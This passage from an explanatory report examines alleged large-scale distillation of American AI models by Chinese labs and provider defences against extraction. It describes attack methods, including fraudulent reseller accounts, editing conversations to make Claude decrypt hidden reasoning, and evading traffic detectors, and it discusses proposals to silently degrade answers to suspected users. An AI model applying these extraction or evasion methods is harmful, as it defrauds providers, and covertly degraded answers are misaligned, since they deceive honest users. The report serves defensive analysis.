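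| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | Mostly Opus | The same |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Reasoning of Opus | The same |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning of Opus 4.8, hacking skills | The same |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Coding and other conversations | The same |
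| NSA, CISA and FBI | Six companies | Since at least late 2024 | "Billions of tokens" | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | None for individual companies |

The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover such different periods. Alibaba's total comes to about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth as large, but it covers only two weeks and comes to about 860,000 exchanges a day.

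An exchange isn't necessarily a training example either. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges that took place over ten days in June, and in most of them Claude cleaned up text that Zhipu had already collected.

### How the companies reached the models

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so a Chinese lab that wants Claude's answers needs an intermediary, usually a reseller. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes a gray market of these resellers, known as transfer stations, which hide the customer's country and spread requests over many accounts. Anthropic says the resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen cards, and that when it bans one account, another takes over. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at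 once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests.

The NSA, CISA and FBI add that companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. A subscription has a fixed price, so a heavy user can pay far less per answer than the API's list price. Cost estimates based on list prices may therefore be much too high for such a campaign.

Some of the September cases involved the accused companies' own customers. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had silently forwarded people's requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period. It accused DeepSeek of doing the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi reportedly answered its customers with its own model, but saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude to make training data.

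A lab can also buy transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, trained on conversations between Claude and other people, which intermediaries had logged and sold. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company and offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set up the reseller to collect the conversations. That is plausible, though reselling American models in China could also simply be profitable.

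Because of these arrangements, the published volumes may be too low or too high. When a lab buys transcripts, the provider's logs record only the customers who originally held the conversations, so a count of the lab's traffic will be too low. The count can also include answers that the lab relayed to its own customers and may never have kept. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the answers it relayed.

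### Evidence for the traffic and the sender

The easiest claim to accept is that large-scale, disguised use took place. Providers log and bill requests, so they're in a good position to know that the traffic occurred, and OpenAI and Google have described similar activity on their own services. However, neither of Anthropic's disclosures cites an outside audit of its counts.

Deciding which requests were for distillation is harder. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive prompts that come from coordinated accounts and focus on a few skills. A company that uses Claude to sort a large archive might produce a similar pattern. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that most distillation is fairly mundane work, in which a developer uses a model to process and refine data it already has. Such work may still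 break a provider's terms, but it isn't the same as copying the model's reasoning.

In February, Anthropic published its best evidence of who sent the requests. It said it had compared IP addresses, request metadata (the technical information that accompanies a request) and infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers through metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its product roadmap, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

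If these descriptions are accurate, chance is an unlikely explanation, especially for the links to individual employees. But they don't show how much of the company was involved. Lambert guessed that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges came from a small team that much of its training organisation didn't know about. That explanation is much less plausible for the 12.1 million exchanges reported in July, some of which Anthropic says passed through DeepSeek's own customer service.

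The September disclosure gives larger numbers but less detail about how Anthropic identified the senders. This matters because the companies shared resellers. After Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second, and some accounts in that pool were also carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore couldn't identify a sender from the pool alone and must have used something else to divide the traffic. In the same publication, it listed web domains and a network address for an operation that ran fake dating apps, so that others could check for them, but it listed nothing comparable for the distillation campaigns. Outsiders have to trust its attributions, though Anthropic may have good reason to keep its methods from the people it is trying to catch.

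The contents of the relayed requests are better evidence. Anthropic describes a user analysing surveillance footage from Chengdu, and an engineer whose request included live passwords from several Chinese companies. Such requests look much more like real customers' work than prompts chosen for training. In principle, the affected customers could also confirm or refute the account by looking for their own data in the requests Anthropic saw.

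The September lists from Anthropic and from NSA, CISA and FBI both include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Anthropic also named Xiaomi and SenseTime, and the agencies also named StepFun. The overlap is only weak corroboration, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities and the agencies don't say how much of their list came from the providers.

A provider can limit how much one customer collects based on the traffic alone, but a government considering sanctions against a particular company must first establish who sent that traffic.

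### Evidence that the answers trained particular models

Although a provider can see its customers' requests, it normally can't see their training runs. Anthropic nevertheless states that Alibaba used the transcripts for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, without explaining how it knows. One possible source is the code the companies had Claude write. SenseTime reportedly had Claude write its distillation software and launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba had it help build the infrastructure for developing models. Such code could easily contain the name of the model in training. Anthropic hasn't published any of it, so this explanation is only a guess.

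DeepSeek has disputed the claim about R1. During *Nature*'s 2025 review of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 hadn't been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web text that included AI-generated material. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, pointed to DeepSeek's own description of using external data to improve R1, but external data can come from many places, including public websites.

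The September advisory is less informative than it should be, because its dates conflict with its claims about which American models helped train which Chinese ones. NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. The twelve include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Both came out after the period the agencies give, and too late for R1 to have learned from them.

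Most of the other models on the list are also too recent. Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and the Gemini 2.5 previews all came out after R1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough. The list also has a "GPT-4 Mini" and a "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't OpenAI product names. The first could be GPT-4o mini, from 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025. The second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano, also from April 2025. At most three of the twelve could have contributed to the original R1.

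The agencies may have used the names to include later versions of the models. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and new versions of V3 until that December, so it could have trained a later V3 on answers from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would make the list more reasonable, but the stated period would still be wrong.

The list also omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that was available while DeepSeek was developing R1. According to Lambert, OpenAI originally complained that DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's hidden reasoning traces, and o1 would have been their obvious source. The advisory therefore adds little to the case about R1, the best-known accusation.

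The models listed in the entry for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so its presence isn't evidence of unauthorised access.

The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September publication doesn't mention this. Anthropic says that only one of its cases involved Fable, and describes Zhipu as targeting the model but giving up because of its safeguards. It also says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot relayed in that ten-day period went to Opus. The government may have had evidence from other sources, or Anthropic may have left something out, but the two accounts don't support each other on this point.

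K3's own answers gave outsiders a separate reason to suspect it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a Russian news report, describes a widely shared screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed K3's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them.

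Training on Claude's answers could produce this behaviour, but so could training on web pages containing other people's conversations with Claude. The relaying that Anthropic later reported suggests a third explanation, that Claude itself may have answered questions sent to Moonshot's service. Testing downloaded weights would rule out relaying, and Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after it introduced the model. Even then, a model that calls itself Claude has probably seen Claude's text somewhere, but the test wouldn't establish how that text got into its training data or how much the model learned from it.

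### Estimates of what the models gained

None of the accusers has published a comparison between a model trained with the disputed answers and the same model trained without them. Outsiders have mostly inferred the effect from the volume of answers.

Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange in February's campaigns, which would give Moonshot and MiniMax a combined 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. For Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, the developers used about 20 billion tokens of example responses. Lambert concluded that the two companies had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

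This is consistent with the s1 experiment, in which 1,000 examples were enough to make a model much better at mathematics, because the s1 student had little experience of long reasoning. DeepSeek had already built R1, so its models had less to learn from a small set of examples.

Volume is an even rougher guide for the September figures. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens. At 2,000 tokens each, they would contain about 300 billion. Anthropic published the number of exchanges but not tokens, so a token estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, even without accounting for how many of the answers were useful.

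Some also argue that copied answers can't take a developer very far. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. Lambert writes in Interconnects that a model has to learn from its own attempts during reinforcement learning, that another model's answers can't replace those attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computing power.

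A hosted model can still help at that stage by writing the problems or grading the attempts. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and that Zhipu had it write tasks and judge outputs. The argument is a good reason to doubt that copied answers explain most of Chinese models' progress, but it doesn't cover everything these companies reportedly got from Claude.

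NSA, CISA and FBI take a much stronger position, calling distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows that a company found the answers worth collecting, but not what it could have achieved without them. The agencies also call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for its final training run misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost.

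Earlier statements from the White House were more modest. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote in April that the copies don't reach the full capabilities of the originals, though their makers can sell them more cheaply. When he accused Moonshot in July, he also alleged that it had bought servers with advanced Nvidia chips that US export controls keep out of China, and had used more such servers in Thailand. If so, nobody can attribute K3's results to distillation alone.

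Analysts disagree about what would happen if distillation stopped. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counts it among the things that help China remain a fast follower in AI. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts only a temporary setback, which would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies with their own data. The Zyphra researcher thinks Chinese experts could write training examples as good as those American labs buy, and that labs prefer distillation mainly because it's cheaper. Judging by the published evidence, distillation probably saved several capable companies time and money, particularly on programming and agent skills, but the evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many months.

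### Replies, double standards and interests

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg about OpenAI's letter, and Alibaba hadn't responded to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* when it reported on Anthropic's June accusation. The newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime less than three months later.

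The Chinese government has responded several times. Gokce (2026) reported in *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* that, after the accusation about K3, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance and objected to making trade and technology political. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry dismissed the September advisory in those terms.

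The Commerce Ministry gave the longest reply, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the accusation baseless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and accused Washington of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' profits. It also objected to the American providers' geographical restrictions as unfair contract terms. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) adds a warning of "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The ministry did not address the fraudulent accounts or the relayed customer requests in either version.

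The charge of double standards has some substance. According to Engadget, OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to training models at xAI, an American company, on OpenAI's output. Yet the agencies list xAI's Grok only among the victims. Zyphra's researcher writes that the company distills from other models. The ministry also says that American companies distill Chinese models, and Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Inkling, a Western model whose developer learned from Kimi. This case differs from the accusations because Kimi's weights are public, so Inkling's developer didn't need disguised accounts to use it. Whether that difference matters legally depends on licences and contracts.

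Critics also point to the sources of the accusers' own training data. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's complaint of intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models on large amounts of other people's writing without asking most of the authors. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This weakens the moral complaint but has no bearing on whether DeepSeek or Alibaba sent the requests.

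In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert accepts that some Chinese labs abuse APIs and wants the abuse stopped, but objects to the phrase "distillation attack". Lambert worries the phrase will discredit a technique that universities and small developers need. A researcher who distills an open-weight model is doing something very different from someone using stolen credit cards, but a rule against "distillation" could affect both.

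The accusers also stand to gain from being believed. Bloomberg noted that free Chinese models threaten companies that charge for access, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In February, Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips. It wrote that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so isn't the evidence it appears to be that the controls have failed. That argument depends on how much the models gained, the subject on which Anthropic published the least evidence. The government had its own reasons to care about timing, since its April memorandum came a month before President Trump's planned trip to Beijing to seek economic concessions, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) pointed out. When Kratsios made the accusation about K3 in July, researchers quoted in Shen's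 *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) objected that there was no evidence for it, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

The reports may still be true, but these doubts are a reason to give more weight to claims that somebody could disprove. If Moonshot never forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, it could show this by opening its server logs to an auditor. The claim that distillation is the "core" of a country's AI strategy can't be settled with logs.

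## Detecting extraction and making it less profitable

A provider can make an extraction campaign less profitable without knowing which company is behind it. It can reveal less in each response, check who its customers are, look for patterns in the traffic, block or charge the accounts it suspects, and alter its responses so that they make worse training data. None of this stops extraction completely, because an attacker's requests look much like those of honest customers. Each defence also burdens honest customers to some degree, so a good one raises the attacker's cost per useful answer much more than theirs.

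### Revealing less

The reasoning trace is usually the most valuable thing a provider can withhold, because student models trained on answers alone tend to gain much less. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning, so the s1 researchers could collect it. Google later hid it, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Hiding the trace does little to protect abilities that are fully visible in the answer, such as writing style. It also makes it harder for honest developers, who pay for the hidden reasoning, to find out why the model went wrong.

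The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task, so the API can't simply leave the trace out of the response. Anthropic's API instead returns the reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the developer's program can't read but sends back with the next message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, explains that a user could edit the conversation before a block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match.

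Many legitimate programs also edit earlier messages, for example to shorten a long conversation or change the available tools. Their developers have to either rework those features or let the API drop the affected blocks. If the API drops them, Claude continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more output tokens. Anthropic limited the disruption by starting with accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, because it sees the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check applies to every API account.

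On several models, Anthropic also prevents one account from using a thinking block that an unlinked account created. This protects private information if a transcript leaks, and makes harvested transcripts less useful to a distiller who has to open new accounts after a ban.

### Verifying customers

Before opening an account, a provider can ask for proof of identity, a working payment card or evidence that a company exists. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for education and research accounts.

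How much these checks help depends on how long a fraudulent account survives. Suppose they make each account cost an attacker $50, and a 2,000-token answer costs ten cents at OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra. If the provider bans the account after 5,000 answers, the checks add one cent to the cost of each answer, an increase of 10%. If the ban comes after 100 answers, they add 50 cents to each, and the total cost is six times the list price.

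Verification can't catch a reseller that passes every check and then sells its access to someone else. It also makes honest customers wait and hand over documents, and a student without a credit card may not get an account.

### Why queries and accounts look innocent on their own

A request to explain a step in a proof could come from a student or from a company collecting explanations of proofs. In published attacks, the queries often come from Wikipedia, exam questions or records of real chats, so an honest customer could have sent any one of them.

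Counting requests per account doesn't help much either. Suppose a campaign makes three million requests a day through 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, and an honest company running an automated coding assistant could easily make more. A limit of 500 a day would hurt that company, while the attacker could get around it by using 6,000 accounts. Anthropic described one network of 20,000 accounts, and a network that size could run the same campaign with only 150 requests a day from each account.

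Researchers have therefore looked for patterns across many queries. PRADA, a detector that Juuti and others published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the nearest one the same customer sent earlier. For an ordinary customer, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many attacks on image classifiers at the time created new queries by slightly changing old ones, which distorted the curve.

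Text queries don't follow this pattern. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) ran the original PRADA on text. It flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector works on a window of 1,500 queries, which may come from one account or many. It converts each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the window and a sample of past traffic:

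MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within past traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

Suppose random pairs of queries from past traffic have an average similarity of 0.30. Queries in an ordinary window have about the same average similarity to one another and to past traffic, so the result is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. An attacker's queries might have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.25 to past traffic, which gives 0.50 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. The detector can pick up this difference even if no single query looks unusual. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of past traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

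Normal traffic in the same window weakens the signal. If a share ρ of the window comes from the attacker, the expected MMD² is multiplied by ρ². At 5%, the 0.30 in the example becomes 0.00075, which is hard to distinguish from random differences between windows. Larger windows vary less. In tests on five pairs of attack and normal traffic, raising the window from 100 queries to 1,500 increased detection at the 5% level from 1.2% to 74.4%.

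The table gives averages over all fourteen pairs in the study, with 1,500 queries per window. The Mahalanobis method scores queries by their distance from the centre of normal traffic. The version of PRADA used here is adapted to text.

| Share of the window that is extraction | MMD | Mahalanobis | Adapted PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
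| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The Mahalanobis method catches more of the heavily diluted attacks, but it also raises a false alarm on one in seven benign windows. An operator with thousands of windows a day would soon start ignoring the alarms.

Liu, Guo and Dong tested an attacker who copies a film-review classifier using queries chosen to resemble normal traffic. This evasion lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%. They didn't test stronger evasion, such as rewriting the queries in another style.

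A provider would probably get worse results than these on a general chat service. Most of the normal traffic in the study came from a single task, such as classifying news or film reviews, so queries on other subjects stood out. The method also needs a record of past traffic that contains no extraction. When 1% of the record was extraction, detection at the 5% level fell by about half. When 5% was extraction, the detector raised alarms on 62.7% of windows of honest traffic. A provider that has unknowingly served large extraction campaigns for months could easily have a record this contaminated.

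In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the same detector on windows of only 50 queries as part of their benchmark of extraction attacks and defences. It flagged every window from an attack that expands three starting questions into about a thousand templated and follow-up questions, but none from an attack that took its prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of which were messages from real chats. The small windows may explain part of that failure. But if an attacker sends the same mix of prompts that real people send, the provider can't detect the attack from the text, however large the window. The provider then has to rely on payment details, timing and other links between accounts.

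### How many alarms are right

If extraction is rare, most of the requests flagged by even an accurate detector can be honest. For example, a service might get 10 million requests a day and use a detector that catches 90% of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The detector would flag about 10,000 honest requests a day, so most of its flags would be wrong if 11,000 or fewer of the daily requests were extraction.

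| | 1% of requests are extraction | 0.01% of requests are extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction requests | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 90,000 | 900 |
| Honest requests | 9,900,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,900 | 9,999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 8% |

Both columns use the same detector, which flags almost the same number of honest requests in each. Only the amount of extraction differs. A customer therefore can't work out how likely it is that a flagged request was really extraction from the 0.1% false-alarm rate alone. A detector's flags also become less reliable as the provider drives attackers away.

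One remedy is to wait for several flags before acting against an account. An honest customer who makes 100 requests in a day has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of getting three or more. An account that sends 860 extraction requests would get about 770 flags.

That calculation assumes that false flags fall at random, and they usually don't. A company that uses a model to write thousands of worked examples for a textbook may trigger the detector every day for the same reason. Blocking a single request on one flag is reasonable, because the customer can rephrase it. Before closing an account, the provider should look for a different kind of evidence, such as a payment card shared with accounts it has already banned.

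### Blocking, banning and charging

On October 12, 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* described the company's current defences and gave an early estimate of their effect. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* divides the defences into three groups: controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and penalties for persistent abusers.

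The classifier screens for requests meant to make Claude reveal its full reasoning, directly or indirectly. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French news report, internal and external teams tested it and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic describing it as "roughly as robust as those that prevent Claude from helping build bioweapons", with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. That is the rate in the table above, so whether most of its flags are correct depends on how much of the traffic is extraction.

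KultureGeek reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an operation began. Faster bans raise the attacker's cost per answer. At 860 requests a day, an account that lasts two hours collects about 70 answers. If the account cost $50 to set up, setup alone costs about 70 cents per answer.

Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds. It does so only where it puts the filter's error rate below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive:

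cost per answer = price per request / share of requests that get through

If the filter stops 90% of a distiller's requests and Anthropic still charges full price for those requests, each answer costs the distiller ten times as much. If it stops 0.1% of honest customers' requests, their average cost per answer rises by only 0.1%. But the textbook company might pay for hundreds of refusals while other honest customers pay for none.

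Blocking extraction also costs the provider money. The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, a trillion tokens would be worth $10 million to $50 million, though discounts and the cost of running the model would make the actual loss smaller. A provider with less money might still hesitate to ban its best customers.

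### What the 90 to 99% figure measures

Anthropic estimated that its new methods had made the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract from its platform "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted by The Straits Times. The estimate doesn't cover final answers, which distillers can still collect and train on, or anything they now take from other companies' models.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic detecting extraction. If some distillers found a method that its systems don't detect, their tokens would be missing from the later count and the fall would look larger than it was. The true reduction may well be large, since preserved thinking closed a specific gap that distillers were using. But a range from tenfold to a hundredfold suggests that Anthropic isn't sure how large.

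A large fall in data can also cause a much smaller fall in what a student learns. Of the two students trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the one with 98% fewer examples scored only about 9 points lower on AIME. A distiller that lost 98% of its supply but kept the most useful examples might see a similarly small drop. The drop would probably be larger if it wanted many different skills, because each needs its own examples. To measure the effect on capability, Anthropic could compare a student trained on the data a distiller could collect before the changes with one trained on what it could collect afterwards.

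### Altering what the attacker trains on

Instead of refusing a suspicious request, a provider can answer it in a way that makes poor training material. For classifiers, this is known as prediction poisoning, and the researchers behind Knockoff Nets were among those who developed it. A student adjusts its weights in a direction that depends on the probabilities it receives. The provider looks for altered probabilities that turn this direction as far as possible from the true one:

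maximise the angle between Gᵀy and Gᵀỹ, with ‖y − ỹ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the true list of probabilities and ỹ is the altered one. The matrix G describes how each class's probability would move the student's weights, and ε limits how far ỹ can be from y. The provider doesn't have the attacker's student, so it estimates G with a model of its own.

For the photograph of a BMW, the model's true probabilities might be 0.70 for car, 0.21 for garbage truck and 0.09 for carrot. If the provider swaps the last two, the top label is still "car", but a student model trained on the result learns that cars look more like carrots than like garbage trucks. A careful attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the label alone. The defence then protects the model no better than returning only labels, and it misleads every honest customer who relies on the probabilities.

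A language model that returns only text has no spare probabilities to alter, so the provider has to change the words. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and others proposed in 2025, does this while the model is choosing each token. It makes the probability of choosing a token proportional to

exp( ln p / τ + λ·Δ )

where p is the model's own probability for the token and τ is the temperature. Δ estimates how much harm a student would suffer from training on that token, and λ sets how much weight the harm gets. With λ = 0, this is ordinary sampling.

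To estimate Δ, the provider takes a small model of its own as a stand-in for the student. It works out the direction g in which a change to the stand-in's weights w would most increase its errors on some test questions, and takes a small step ε that way. It then compares the two versions:

Δ = [ ln p(token; w + εg) − ln p(token; w) ] / ε

If the damaged version gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token tends to push a student's weights towards the damage. Here is an invented choice between three tokens, with τ = 1 and λ = 0.5:

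| Token | Original probability | Δ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.600 | −1 | 0.355 |
| then | 0.399 | +1 | 0.642 |
| banana | 0.001 | +2 | 0.003 |

The method now ranks "then" highest, which does a student more harm and would still read naturally. "Banana" would do the most harm, but it remains very unlikely because the model originally gave it almost no probability. A larger λ would harm the student more, but it would also make the text stranger for the user. The method works only if the attacker's student responds to training much as the stand-in does.

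### A honeypot made of useless facts

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) propose wasting the attacker's queries while keeping the answers correct. For each of several fields, they built a network of 1,500 true but useless topics. One medical topic is humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. They kept a topic only if training on it barely changed a test model's score, and they linked each one to three others.

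When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence to the answer that mentions one of these topics. Some extraction programs choose their next question from the terms in previous answers. When such a program asks about humoral pathology, the answer mentions three more useless topics, and the program can spend much of its budget on topics in the network.

In tests with GPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the surrogate, the defence reduced the surrogate's agreement with the target by 6.2% on average, without reducing accuracy for honest users. The gain is modest and depends on how the attacker works, because the defence can't steer an attacker who uses a fixed list of questions.

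The test for suspicion is also crude. Every query starts with a score of 0.20. It gets another 0.15 if it has at least eight tokens, and up to 0.15 for words such as "define", "explain" and "which". The score also rises with the number of queries in the session, by up to 0.35, and the extra sentences begin when the total exceeds 0.60. If the provider expects an attacker to send 1,000 queries, a question of eight or more tokens with such a word crosses the threshold at the 143rd query in a session. A medical student revising for an exam could ask that many questions, though the only harm would be a true but irrelevant sentence at the end of each answer. An attacker who divides the work among many sessions would take longer to trigger it, as Dai and Dong acknowledge.

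### What held up in the October benchmark

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues covers six attacks and ten defences, three of which make responses less useful for training. For those three, the target was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the surrogate a 7-billion-parameter one, with 1,000 queries per attack. DOGe retrains part of the model so that its text misleads models trained on it, and trace rewriting has a model reword each answer before the provider releases it. The table shows how many percentage points each defence raised or lowered the surrogate's average accuracy on six tests.

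| Attack | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the target's responses | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| Expand a few questions, then imitate | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Imitate, then learn to prefer the target's responses to its own | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine results shows a drop of more than about one point, and two of the surrogates improved slightly. Trace rewriting was the most consistent method, but its effect was small. A provider couldn't count on any of these methods to stop a competitor.

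The benchmark may not be a fair test of the defences, however. In a separate experiment with Llama models, simple imitation gave the surrogate 60.7% accuracy after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundred times as many answers made almost no difference, most of the surrogate's score probably came from its earlier training. The same may be true of the Qwen surrogate, in which case there was little copied ability for a defence to remove. A better test would use a target with long reasoning traces and a surrogate that gains 20 or 30 points from them.

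The two adaptive attacks in the benchmark rewrite the responses before training, one by paraphrasing them and the other by translating them into French and back. Liu and colleagues tried these only against watermarks meant to survive training, so the results don't show whether rewriting would defeat antidistillation sampling. Rewriting also lowered the surrogate's accuracy, by 0.1 to 3.6 points for paraphrasing and 5 to 11 points for translation. Simpler cleaning may be enough in some cases, since Libon and colleagues undid much of one defence just by deleting repetitive passages.

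On this evidence, a provider should work on hiding reasoning and linking accounts before it tries altering text. The best support for hiding reasoning is that student models learn much less without the reasoning to train on. Linking accounts has less published evidence, but it is the only one of these measures that works when an attacker copies ordinary customers' prompts.

### Whether to tell the customer

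The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends subtly altering the responses that suspected distillers receive, presumably because altered responses work best when the recipient doesn't know about them. An attacker who receives an error can change the request and try again, while one who receives a subtly worse answer may train on it for weeks.

Anthropic had already tried an invisible intervention for a related purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced safeguards against using the model to develop competing models. The safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective, without the user seeing this, by methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal calculations (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It contrasted them with its safeguards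 against distillation, which were visible. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, believed Anthropic had never announced silent interventions of this kind before. Later that month, Anthropic reversed its decision to keep the safeguards invisible.

Invisible alteration is risky partly because it can harm honest customers. In the base-rate example, where 0.01% of requests are extraction, 92% of the altered responses would go to them. A developer might ship worse code, and a researcher might publish a misleading test of the model. Neither would complain, because neither would know the responses had been altered. Visible blocks produce complaints, which a provider can use to find out how often its detector is wrong.

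A provider that still wants to follow the advisory could alter responses only for accounts that show several independent signs of extraction. It could also choose alterations that would do little harm to a legitimate user flagged by mistake, such as an irrelevant sentence about humoral pathology rather than deliberately weakened code.

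## Redoing the threat model when the attacker has the weights

The defences against extraction all run on the provider's servers, because every request to a hosted model passes through them. An attacker who has the weights can run the model elsewhere, so the provider has no requests to limit, inspect or alter. The attacker also doesn't need to train a surrogate, because the weights are already an exact copy of the model.

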